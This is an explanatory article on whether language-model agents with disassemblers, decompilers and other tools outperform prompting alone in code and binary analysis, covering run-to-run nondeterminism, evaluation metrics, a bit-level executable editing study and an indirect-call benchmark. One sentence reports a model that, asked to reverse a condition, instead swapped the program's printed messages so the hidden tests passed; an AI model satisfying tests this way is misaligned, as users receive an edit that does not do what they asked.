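# Language Model Agents with Analysis Tools versus Prompting Alone for Code and Binary Analysis

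## What is compared and how it is measured

Program analysis means finding out what software does. An analyst may start from source code, the text that programmers write, or from a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from that text. Programmers analyse source code to find and fix bugs. Security researchers often have only the binary, as when they study malware. Both groups rely on specialised tools. A disassembler turns machine instructions into a readable list, and a decompiler reconstructs approximate source code. Static analysers examine a program without running it, while debuggers run it and pause it so the analyst can inspect its memory.

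A large language model can answer questions about a program by reading it in the prompt. When given access to analysis tools, it can also run them and reason over their output. Researchers have compared the two approaches on accuracy, cost and agreement between repeated runs. Their results disagree, partly because the studies use different baselines.

### One function in three forms

Take a small function, written in the language C, that decides whether a user may open a file:

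```c
int may_open(struct user *u) {
    return level_of(u) >= 3;
}
```

It calls another function, `level_of`, which sits in a different source file, and returns 1 if the result is 3 or more and 0 otherwise. After compilation, a disassembler would print something like this for `may_open`, with memory addresses on the left:

```
401150:  sub    rsp, 8
401154:  call   401130
401159:  cmp    eax, 2
40115c:  setg   al
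40115f:  add    rsp, 8
401163:  movzx  eax, al
401166:  ret
```

The `call` line runs the function at address 401130, `cmp` compares its result with 2, and `setg` records whether the result was greater. The names have gone, and the compiler has rewritten "3 or more" as "greater than 2". Ghidra, a decompiler from the US National Security Agency, would turn the instructions back into roughly this:

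```c
bool FUN_00401150(undefined8 param_1)
{
  int iVar1;
  iVar1 = FUN_00401130(param_1);
  return 2 < iVar1;
}
```

Labels such as `FUN_00401150` and `param_1` are placeholders. The security researcher Edward J. Schwartz published Ghidra's real output for a function from the Linux program `ls`, where the function and its parameters also have only placeholder names. The names of standard library functions remain, so a reader can work out that the code compares two file names by whatever follows the last dot.

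The three listings don't show whether a user whose stored level is 0 can open the file, because that depends on `level_of`. Suppose `level_of` returns the stored level for everyone except user number 1337, for whom it returns 9. Then user 1337 can open the file even with a stored level of 0, but an analyst learns this only by opening `level_of`. A model that sees only the source of `may_open` may well infer from the name that `level_of` just reads the stored level, and wrongly conclude that no such user can open the file. Grounding means basing claims on tool outputs about the program at hand instead of on such a guess. Functions like `may_open` are common enough. Hex-Rays' *Comparisons of MIPS disassembly and decompilation*, a page by the maker of another decompiler, includes a function whose whole body checks whether the results of two other functions are equal.

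### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, code in the prompt, a person supplies source code or the raw bytes of a binary with a question, and the model answers. With pasted tool output, someone first runs a disassembler or decompiler and puts the result in the prompt. Both count as unassisted prompting because the model cannot call any tools, although pasted output already gives it much of what a tool would provide.

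*Reforge* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) tested seven models on pasted tool output. Each model received Ghidra's output for functions from stripped binaries (binaries without their symbol names), along with call relationships and a control-flow summary, and was asked for each function's original name. Ignoring case and separators, the models reproduced the exact name 1.9% to 7.1% of the time. Very different models scored close together and tended to fail on the same functions, so Koller and Schmidt suspect that the information in the input mattered more than the model. Function bodies contained a median of two meaningful word fragments, not counting Ghidra's placeholders. The corpus was 15 small synthetic programs, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for real software. If missing information is the limit, a model able to fetch more could overcome it.

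*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 papers, distinguishes a bare model from an agent. A bare model turns one prompt into one response, while an agent repeatedly observes the current state, chooses an action, carries it out and reasons over the result. The agent's actions can include running static analysers, debuggers, compilers and fuzzers (programs that feed another program large numbers of unusual inputs). The survey also found that researchers use "agent" loosely, for anything from one model with a tool to a team of models with planners and critics.

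The loop also helps with decompiled programs that are too long for a model to read at once. Radey, West and Fawaz (2026) point out in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* that the usual workaround, splitting the code into chunks and reading them in order, loses functions and variables defined outside the current chunk. A model in a loop can request `FUN_00401130` by name and skip the rest of the program, though it may also fail to request that function.

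The fourth arrangement adds iterative feedback. The model proposes an answer, the harness (the software around the model) checks it and returns errors, test results or scores, and the model tries again. In the running example, the harness could run the program as user 1337 with level 0 and report whether the file opened. This arrangement overlaps with a plain tool loop, since a model that can call a compiler can also check its own work.

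A tool loop differs from a prompt containing the code in both what information reaches the model and who selects it. Testing a model with tool output pasted into its prompt helps separate these effects. If a model with a pasted listing does as well as one that can call the disassembler, the benefit came from the listing. If the tool loop still does better, choosing what to look at next probably helped, though the loop may also have used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which can improve results on its own.

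### One tool loop, step by step

Here is how an agent with access to Ghidra might handle the question about the user with level 0.

| Step | What happens | What settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness joins the instructions, the question and a list of tools into a prompt | Fixed rules |
| 2 | The model writes a request to decompile the function at 401150 | The model |
| 3 | The harness parses that text into a tool call | Fixed rules |
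| 4 | Ghidra returns the decompiled function | The tool: same input and settings, normally the same output |
| 5 | The harness adds the output to the model's context | Fixed rules |
| 6 | The model requests the function at 401130, or answers straight away | The model |
| 7 | Ghidra returns the function, if the model requested it | The tool |
| 8 | The model reads the branch for user 1337 and answers | The model |

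*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the cycle in rounds. In round $r$, the agent has a state $S_r$, the model generates text $Y_r$, the harness parses it into an action $A_r$, a tool returns an observation $O_r$, and all of this goes into the state for the next round. The model produces only $Y_r$, but $O_r$ depends on $A_r$, so even a deterministic decompiler returns the same text in two runs only if the model requested the same function in both. An agent that answers at step 6 is still guessing, even though all the tool output it has received is correct.

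The harness's fixed rules also affect an agent's score. Harnesses differ in how they handle malformed requests and timeouts, and some shorten long outputs before the model sees them. *ICALL-BENCH* (2026), a test of reasoning across several functions in a binary, therefore attributes an agent's score to the model and the harness together.

### Why repeated runs differ

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

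$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or provider chooses. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the top candidate has a probability of 63.7%, so a program that samples at random from these probabilities picks another token more than a third of the time. At temperature 0.5, the top candidate's probability rises to 86.9%. A temperature of 0 would require dividing by zero, so software usually handles that setting by taking the highest-scoring token every time.

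That removes the random draw, but answers to the same prompt can still differ because of rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the differences to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and its numerical routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt sent twice can get slightly different token scores, and the top token changes where two are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same changes between decoding a prompt alone and decoding it in a batch.

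The company requested 1,000 completions of a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, these routines increased processing time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with these routines built into the serving software SGLang. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can therefore get repeatable output if they accept slower processing, but customers of a proprietary model depend on what its provider offers.

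When a model calls tools in a loop, one different token can change which tool it calls and everything after that, whereas in a chat it may change only the wording. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs with identical settings. The study used SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a real software issue and the result is checked with unit tests. It tested three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the full benchmark. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Even at temperature 0, one combination ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

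Two runs at temperature 0 show how a small early difference can change the outcome. The task was to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run looked in only one file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Temperature 0 delayed such splits, moving the median first difference from token 5 to token 56 for one agent. But that agent solved only 20.4% of tasks at temperature 0, compared with 31.4% at temperature 1.

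### Tools can vary too

A deterministic tool returns the same output whenever it gets the same input and settings. Most disassemblers and compilers come close to this, but there are documented exceptions. Koller and Schmidt cite a 2022 report to Ghidra's developers in which repeated exports of decompiled C code from one binary for MIPS processors differed. The same report described exports for the more common x86, x86-64 and ARM processors as deterministic. To check their own data, Koller and Schmidt decompiled 60 x86-64 binaries twice with one version of Ghidra. The two runs gave byte-identical output for all 1,884 functions, which also matched output produced months earlier on a different computer.

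Static analysers can also give different results on repeated runs. Miao, Mordahl and colleagues studied this in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Nondeterministic Behavior in Static Analysis Tools*. The accompanying dataset, *Artifact for An Extensive Empirical Study of Nondeterministic Behavior in Static Analysis* (2023), has 43 distinct entries in which developers or users of four analysers for Java and Android programs reported or fixed such behaviour. Dynamic analysis is even more prone to this, because a program that reads the clock or the network may behave differently each time a debugger runs it. Before attributing variation to the model, an experimenter should run the tools twice and compare the results.

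### The measures

Accuracy is the share of tasks that a system gets right. It suits questions with one answer, but a search for security flaws can go wrong in two ways, and researchers count them separately. Write $TP$ for the real flaws that a system reports, $FP$ for false positives, and $FN$ for the real flaws that it misses. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

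A scanner that flags every line has perfect recall but very low precision. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for the add-on packages that extend AI agents and compared its results with hand-assigned labels. Its precision was 86.7%, so about 13 of every 100 packages it flagged were false alarms. Its recall was 82.5%, so it missed about 17 of every 100 packages that had a problem. Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing about the flaws that the system did not find.

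Run-to-run variance is how much results differ when the same system repeats the same task with the same settings. Researchers usually report it as the standard deviation of the score across runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a related figure, the standard deviation of accuracy across 12 runtime configurations with random sampling switched off. This figure isolates numerical effects, but it does not measure the spread a user would see from one unchanged set-up.

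Two further measures look at each task over several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Suppose that an experimenter runs a task $n$ times and that $s$ of the runs succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the two for each task as follows, and then average over all tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

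The fraction in the pass@k formula is the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs that contain no success, and the fraction in the pass^k formula is the share that contain only successes. Pass@k is the relevant measure when something, such as a test suite, can identify the successful run, but a user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones benefits little from one correct run in three.

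An example with ten tasks shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a system solves each task with probability 0.7, independently on each attempt. It averages seven solved tasks per run, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 1.45$. About 15% of its runs will solve nine or ten tasks, and about 15% will solve five or fewer, so a single run is a poor estimate of its average. Its pass@3 is $1 - 0.3^3 = 97.3\%$ and its pass^3 is $0.7^3 = 34.3\%$. Another system always solves the same seven tasks and never solves the other three. It also averages seven, but its standard deviation is zero, and its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 70%.

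Real agents are only partly consistent from run to run. One that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 63.5% of tasks on average. If it had had that same chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 10% of tasks in all five runs (pass^5) and more than 99% in at least one of five (pass@5). The measured values were 49.1% and 76.2%, so the agent consistently solved many tasks, consistently failed many others, and had mixed results on the rest. For the typical spread in their data, they calculate that reliably detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting an improvement of one point takes about 36.

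Accuracy and repeatability are separate measures. An agent that gives the same wrong answer on every run has no run-to-run variance, and a change that makes an agent more consistent may leave its average score the same or lower it.

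## Editing small executables with and without a disassembler listing

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, measured how much pasted tool output, in this case a disassembler listing, helps by itself. Six models had to change a small compiled program's behavior by editing its bits. They had the listing in half of the runs. Maintainers face this task when they have lost a program's source code or can no longer rebuild it.

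### The experiment

Each model received an executable written out as zeros and ones, and a short request to change it. The executable was about 1.5 kilobytes and built for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm processor architecture. The model responded with edits, each giving a sequence of bits to find in the file and a sequence to replace it with. It had one attempt, with no tools or feedback.

The 100 tasks are variants of 20 small generated programs, and each corresponds to changing one line of source code. In 15 tasks, the reference solution changes only data, such as text that the program prints. The other 85 require edits to instructions: 20 change a value, 30 change a decision, and 35 insert new logic.

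The experiment also varied how much information about the source code the prompt included. Level A included none, level B gave declarations with one-line comments but no code, level C an older version of the source, level D the source file, and level E the exact source change. Six models each attempted 100 tasks at all five levels, with and without the listing, for a total of 6,000 runs.

A script ran four checks on each answer in order and recorded the first failure. The checks were whether the model finished within its output limit, whether it gave an edit, whether the edit fitted the file (for instance, whether the file contained the sequence to replace), and whether the edited program passed all 5 to 8 hidden tests. When a test failed, the script compared the edit with the region that the reference solution changes and recorded "wrong place", "wrong change" (the right region with the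 wrong content) or "broke the rest" (only the old behaviour failed). Of the 3,519 unsolved runs, only 548 reached the tests.

| Model | Solved, bits only | Solved, with listing | Hit output limit, bits only | Mean output tokens, bits only | Mean output tokens, with listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super | 5% | 18% | 450 of 500 | 30,104 | 26,761 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9% | 28% | 428 of 500 | 54,792 | 42,575 |
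| Qwen3-235B | 14% | 22% | 64 of 500 | 20,171 | 12,952 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 38% | 0 of 500 | 3,260 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 48% | 98% | 254 of 500 | 42,985 | 7,240 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 100% (498 of 500) | 0 of 500 | 1,363 | 1,058 |

The output limit was 60,000 tokens, except for Nemotron-3 Super, whose provider stopped it at 32,768. Each pair of runs was identical except for whether the model had the disassembler listing. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, only the run with the listing succeeded in 256 pairs, and only the run without it succeeded in 4. For Claude Opus 5.5, the counts were 9 and 2, a difference that chance could explain.

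Source code was a poor substitute for the listing. Without a listing, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 33 of 100 tasks at level A and 60 at level D. With the listing and no source code, it solved 96. Source code specifies what a program should do, but it doesn't show where the compiler put each instruction or which bits encode it. Claude Opus 5.5 benefited a little, going from 94 solved tasks at level A to all 100 at levels C, D and E. For the other four models, the tests showed no effect of source information, with or without the listing.

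### What the listing saves: task D2_04

In task D2_04, which involves changing a decision in the program's instructions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded both with and without the listing. It wrote 49,516 tokens with only the bits and 3,730 with the listing, over 90% fewer.

Much of that difference is the work of decoding. The `may_open` function from the previous section can illustrate it. Compiled for AArch64, the comparison with 2 could be the instruction `cmp w0, #2`, which takes up four bytes:

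```
in the file:     00011111 00001000 00000000 01110001
bytes reversed:  01110001 00000000 00001000 00011111
split up:        0111000100 | 000000000010 | 00000 | 11111
meaning:         compare    | with 2       | w0    | keep no result
```

A model with only the bits has to find where the code begins, group the bytes in fours, reverse each group and split it into fields, which differ between kinds of instruction. Code makes up 42% to 45% of these files, enough for roughly 160 instructions, and the model may have to decode many of them before it finds the one to change. A disassembler does all the decoding in advance and prints each instruction, such as `cmp w0, #2`, next to its address. Changing the 2 in that instruction to 3 flips only one bit, turning the instruction's second byte, as stored in the file, from `00001000` into `00001100`.

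DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could evidently decode bits, but it often ran out of tokens doing so. Given only the bits, it finished 246 of its 500 runs within the token limit and solved 238 of those. With a lower limit of 20,000 tokens, it would have solved only 102, so its 48% success rate depends partly on the limit chosen. A higher limit would probably raise the rate further, although the unfinished runs may also include the harder tasks.

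The disassembler listing made the prompt longer but lowered this model's cost per solved run from 11 cents to 1.2 cents, because the model wrote much less. For Claude Opus 5.5, the cost rose from 5.5 to 6.4 cents, because its answers were short with or without the listing, so the listing mostly added input.

### Two bottlenecks

Chacón Sartori calls the difficulty of turning bits into instructions the decoding bottleneck, and measures it by how much the listing helps. The results for data edits support this interpretation. Some of the text to be changed appears in the file exactly as the request quotes it, so a model can find it without understanding any instructions. Given only the bits, gpt-oss-120b solved 63 of its 75 data runs but only 26 of its 425 instruction runs, and in 20 of those 26 it changed no instruction. In one run, a model asked to reverse a condition left the condition unchanged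 and swapped the program's two printed messages, which satisfied the hidden tests.

Models can still fail to produce a correct edit when they can read every instruction. With the listing, gpt-oss-120b solved 70 of the 75 runs that change data and 114 of the 250 that change a value or a decision in the instructions, but only 6 of the 175 that insert logic. Among the four weaker models, MiniMax-M3 did best on inserted logic, solving 11 of 175 runs, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 171.

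The listing also changed how gpt-oss-120b failed. With only the bits, 90 of its 103 test failures were edits in the wrong place. With the listing, its most common test failure was a wrong instruction in the right place. The model could use the listing to find where to edit, but it still had to encode the new instruction itself, which is a job for an assembler (the tool that turns readable instructions into machine code).

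However, most of the four weaker models' failed runs with the listing never reached the tests, because the models ran out of tokens or gave edits that did not fit the file. Some of these failures were clerical, and a harness that returned "sequence not found" might have let the model try again. Each run allowed only one attempt, so the experiment cannot show how much of the second bottleneck such feedback would remove.

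### An error that the listing invites

A disassembler prints an AArch64 instruction as one number with its most significant byte first. The instruction in the example above appears as `7100081f` in hexadecimal, with two characters per byte. The file stores the same bytes in the opposite order, `1f 08 00 71`. If a model copies the number from the listing into its edit, the edit therefore targets a byte sequence that the file does not contain.

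Chacón Sartori counted 228 of these byte-order slips with the listing and 14 without it. Depending on the model, they made up between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the four weaker models' edits that did not fit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 made none. The listing was correct every time, but the weaker models treated its notation, which is meant for human readers, as a copy of the file.

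A simple program can catch the slip before applying an edit by checking that the sequence does not occur in the file as written but occurs exactly once after reversing each group of four bytes. Correcting the slips this way would have solved 65 of the 242 affected runs. Qwen3-235B would have solved about a fifth more runs with the listing but still been far behind the two strongest models.

### One bit short

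Claude Opus 5.5 failed 11 of its 1,000 runs. In ten of those failures, the edited code differed from the compiler's version by one bit. In eight of the ten, the task was to make a program that already rejected numbers above an upper bound also reject numbers below a lower bound.

Suppose the program should accept only 5 to 100. Compilers often check both bounds with one comparison. The compiled code subtracts 5 and rejects the input if the result, read as an unsigned number (one that cannot be negative), is greater than 95. For the input 3, the subtraction gives −2, which is 4,294,967,294 when its bits are read as unsigned, so the program rejects it. The model wrote the right subtraction and comparison but kept the original program's signed "greater than" condition. Since −2 is not greater than 95, the edited program would accept 3.

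All eight failures occurred without the listing and at levels A and B, where the prompt contains no code. To test how stable these failures were, Chacón Sartori repeated the ten prompts for this program at those levels until each had six answers. Of the 60 answers, 17 were right, and the other 43 all kept the signed condition. Nine of the ten prompts got at least one right answer, but only one got all six right. Retrying until an edit passed good tests could therefore have produced a working edit for nearly all of these prompts.

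### How far the results reach

The listing both decodes the bits and presents the bytes more compactly. In a control experiment that separated these effects at levels A and B, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 191 of 200 runs with bits, 194 with plain hexadecimal and all 200 with the listing, so shorter notation alone accounted for three of the nine additional runs solved. The other five models had no such control, so some of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 50-point gain may come from the more compact presentation.

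The programs are also tiny and easy to edit. Every AArch64 instruction is four bytes long, so replacing one never shifts the next, whereas x86-64 instructions vary in length. In 34 of the 35 tasks that insert logic, the reference solution uses padding that the compiler left after the function. Real fixes tend to be larger than one line, and Chacón Sartori cites medians of 7 changed lines for security fixes and 16 for other bug fixes. The prompt needs nine characters for each byte of the file, so a one-megabyte executable would take about nine million characters. Large binaries therefore need a tool that selects what the model sees.

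Each prompt got a single answer, apart from the repeats for that one program, so the 98% for Claude Opus 5.5 provides little information about its run-to-run variance.

### Predicting what code will output

Tools can take over mechanical jobs such as decoding instructions and doing calculations. In a December 2025 experiment, researchers asked four models to work out by reasoning alone what 427 short Python programs would return for 12 inputs each, including edge cases and invalid inputs. The models were DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, all now well behind the best available. Their accuracy ranged from about 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the kind of input.

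Computation errors were the most common mistake. One model added 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 and got 9 instead of 8, and others miscounted lists or converted numbers wrongly. The researchers took 439 of these failures, wrote a correct Python expression for each failed calculation, and ran it. They then gave the model the result and the correct part of its earlier reasoning, and asked it to finish. This cut the errors to 181, which is 58% fewer overall and 55% to 63% fewer for individual models.

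In the remaining failures, some models did not use the correct result in their reasoning. Others misread a loop or a branch, carried an earlier mistake forward or made a new one. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) reports a similar problem in mathematics. Models ignored a correct tool output in favour of their own reasoning in at least 15% of errors for every combination of the four models and four datasets tested.

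The 58% figure is hard to apply to an agent because people found the faulty step and wrote the calculation, which an agent would have to do itself. The figure was also measured only on answers already known to be wrong. Since answers vary between runs, some might have been right on a second try without any tool.

Newer models still make mistakes when they have to predict what code does without running it. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested models on 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs, with tools disabled. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, predicted the final output correctly in 93.0% of cases with shorter runs and 77.0% of those with longer runs. It predicted the values of variables partway through a loop correctly 65.5% of the time. One of the longer cases processes a 1,002-character string and prints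 251502, which anyone with a Python interpreter can find by running the program.

An agent could do the same, so *Codoku* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) uses puzzles that an agent cannot solve just by running the given code. Each is a program with blanks for variables, constants and operators. The completed program must return a given value, follow a given path through the code and use only the listed constants. A toy example has 16,200 possible fillings, of which six are valid. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on 300 puzzles as agents with the usual tools and a checker that reported the first violated rule. The best model solved 54% of the large puzzles. This shows that agents still often fail when they have to work out what to run, but not how much the tools helped, because Li and colleagues did not test the models without them.

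## Recovering call targets in whole binaries

The executables in the bit-editing experiment were small enough to paste into a prompt. Real binaries can contain thousands of functions, and even identifying which function an instruction calls may require evidence from several of them. *ICALL-BENCH*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tests this task on 50 real programs. It compares models that receive a binary's full disassembly in the prompt with agents that inspect the binary themselves.

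### Calls through a pointer

In `may_open`, the `call` instruction contains the address of the function to run. An indirect call instead takes the address from a register or memory at run time. The code below is shortened from an example in *BinDSA* (Gao and Yin, 2025), which presents an analyser for such calls. The comments show simplified machine instructions.

```c
void foo(void) {
    y = func1;      // mov [rsp+0x58], address of func1
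    z.d = func2;    // mov [rsp+0x50], address of func2
    bar(&z);        // mov rdi, rsp;  call bar
}

void bar(stream *arg1) {
    arg1->d();      // mov rdx, [rdi+0x50];  call rdx
}
```

The register `rsp` holds the address of `foo`'s working memory, and `rdi` carries the argument that `foo` passes to `bar`. The code of `bar` shows only that it calls the function whose address is stored 0x50 bytes into the object. When `foo` calls `bar`, that function is `func2`. The address of `func1` is stored eight bytes further on, in an unrelated variable. Gao and Yin report that an older analyser, BPA, treats both locations as one block of memory and lists both functions as targets. If a third function also calls `bar`, its object may hold a different address, so finding every target requires checking every caller.

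Names can mislead even when the source code is available. *Neuro-Symbolic Indirect-Call Analysis under Opaque Pointers* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a call in the web server nginx that goes through one of three similar fields in a structure. Across nginx's modules, the three fields hold 41 functions that take the same arguments, and only the 25 in the field the call uses are targets. Eight of the 25 have names ending in `_create_conf`, but so do five of the six functions in one of the other fields. An earlier analyser, SEA, which uses a language model to match calls with functions, returned all 25 targets and 17 functions that are not targets.

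Standard reverse-engineering tools often fail to resolve indirect calls. The compression program bzip2, one of the 50 programs in *ICALL-BENCH*, has a function that stores the address of `default_bzalloc` in a structure. `BZ2_decompress` later calls `default_bzalloc` through that structure. According to *Disa* (2025), neither Ghidra nor IDA, a commercial disassembler and decompiler, resolves that call. An agent can get readable code from its tools, but it may have to trace the address from one function to the other itself.

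Earlier tests required less searching. *CG-Bench* (2025) gave models the relevant source snippets for 104 call sites, and the best of four models was 69.7% accurate. In *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to list all the calls between functions in source programs that averaged about five functions each. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average F1 of 72.9%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Some of the model's apparent false positives may be real calls, because the answer key contains only the calls made when each program ran on a single input.

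### How *ICALL-BENCH* marks an answer

The 50 programs, half in C and half in C++, come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Each has 27 to 7,991 functions, with an average of 941, and 21 to 7,473 indirect calls. The researchers made 100 binaries by compiling each program twice with GCC, once without optimisation (`-O0`) and once at a common optimisation level (`-O2`), and stripping out the symbol names.

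The researchers built the answer key by fuzzing each program for 24 hours on a 96-core machine and recording which functions its indirect calls reached. They then replayed the inputs to confirm the results, which left 40,564 pairs of a call site and a target. Because fuzzing cannot prove that a call never reaches a function, they also edited the source code before compiling it. They gave some existing calls additional targets, inserted 802 new calls whose complete target sets they knew, and added decoy functions that resemble real targets but that no indirect call reaches. These additions don't appear in the public versions of the programs, so a model cannot have memorised them.

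For a binary $p$, let $\hat G_i$ be the set of targets that a system reports for call site $i$, and $G_i^+$ the set of confirmed targets. Let $E$ be the sites with confirmed targets, $X$ the injected sites with exactly known target sets $G_i^e$, and $N$ the decoys. Finally, let $\hat T$ be all the functions that the system reports anywhere in the binary. The system passes the binary only if all three of these conditions hold:

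$$G_i^+ \subseteq \hat G_i \ \text{ for all } i \in E, \qquad \hat G_i \setminus G_i^e = \emptyset \ \text{ for all } i \in X, \qquad \hat T \cap N = \emptyset$$

To pass a binary, the system must report every confirmed target, add nothing at the injected calls with known target sets, and never report a decoy. The success rate is the share of binaries that it passes. Suppose the call in `bar` reached `func2` during fuzzing. The answer `func2` would be acceptable, and so would `func1` and `func2` together, because the answer key does not rule out `func1`. With an empty answer, the system would fail the whole binary. If the researchers had injected the call and knew that `func2` was its only target, the system would also fail the binary if it added `func1`.

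The rule is strict about missed targets. If a system got each site right 99% of the time, with errors independent across sites, it would pass about 81% of binaries with 21 scored sites and 37% of those with 100. In practice, errors cluster. The best agent got 742 call sites wrong in the 19 binaries it failed, an average of 39 each.

The rule is also lenient, because nobody knows all the real targets. Li and colleagues, who described the nginx call, tested their analyser, FACET, on 14 C programs. It reported 6,828 pairs of a call and a target that no test run had exercised. Two authors read the source code for every pair, with a third settling disagreements, and judged 37.4% to be possible. The 24 hours of fuzzing in *ICALL-BENCH* may miss fewer targets than the test suites or realistic workloads run in that study, and the final six hours added little. Still, a system can pass a binary while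 missing real targets, so the success rates are upper limits.

### The disassembly in the prompt or behind a tool

In the model-only regime, the prompt contains the disassembly of every executable section, the program's data and the list of call sites. Tools produce this text beforehand, but the model cannot use them itself and must return all the targets in one answer.

In the static regime, the benchmark's default, an agent receives the same binary in a container with objdump, radare2 and other inspection tools. It may write scripts, but it may not run the binary or use the internet. Each run ends after three hours or 600 turns. The model-only prompt contains all the code available to the agent, but the agent can choose what to read, use programs to search and calculate, and work in many steps.

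Only 50 of the 100 binaries produce a prompt of less than one million tokens, so the comparison uses those. Tools raised the success rate of all five models, by 30 to 58 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 32% to 88%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 16% to 74%. Without tools, the 50 runs of each model ended as follows:

| Model without tools | Passed | Wrong answer | Exceeded context limit | Incomplete answer |
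|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 27 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 42 | 7 | 0 |

Some runs exceeded the context limit even on these binaries. One likely reason is that models count tokens differently and need room for their reasoning. *ICALL-BENCH* counts these runs as failures because it considers context size part of a model's ability. For most models, they explain only a small part of the gap between results with and without tools. If every such run had succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed 46% of the binaries and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 24%, still far below their results with tools. In most of their failures, the models had the full listing and answered incorrectly.

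By contrast, 17 of Claude Opus 5's 26 failures were incomplete answers or runs that exceeded the limit. It gave complete answers for 33 binaries and passed 24 of them. Tools may therefore help it largely because it no longer has to fit the listing, its reasoning and the answer into one response.

In the logs, agents opened the functions relevant to a call, worked out how the program chose its target, and followed pointer values from one function to the next, which may explain the rest of the gain. But the tool loop also let them run scripts and take far more steps. The study didn't test a setup in between, such as a prompt containing only the relevant functions, so it can't separate the benefit of selecting code from the benefit of running computations on it. Tool loops also don't always do better than prompting. In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), pasting in a whole program decompiled by IDA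 produced higher average scores than interactive runs, although some pasted formats made certain strong models worse.

Agents with tools still struggled with large programs. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 72 of the 100 binaries, including 44 of the 50 that fit in the prompt (88%), so it passed 28 of the 50 larger ones (56%). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 74% of the smaller binaries and, by the same subtraction, 9 of the 50 larger ones (18%). Part of this drop comes from the scoring rule, because a binary with more calls gives an agent more chances to fail. Compiler optimisation had much less effect, and each agent's success rates at `-O0` and `-O2` differed by at most six percentage points.

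### Adding internet access and execution

In the open-world regime, agents could also search the internet, install any tool and run the binary. The table shows the results for all 100 binaries. "Lost" counts binaries that an agent passed only in the static regime, and "gained" counts those it passed only in the open-world regime.

| Model and harness | Static tools | Open world | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
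| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81% | 80% | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 72% | 62% | 17 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode | 46% | 57% | 10 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, ZCode | 25% | 22% | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 23% | 27% | 11 | 15 |

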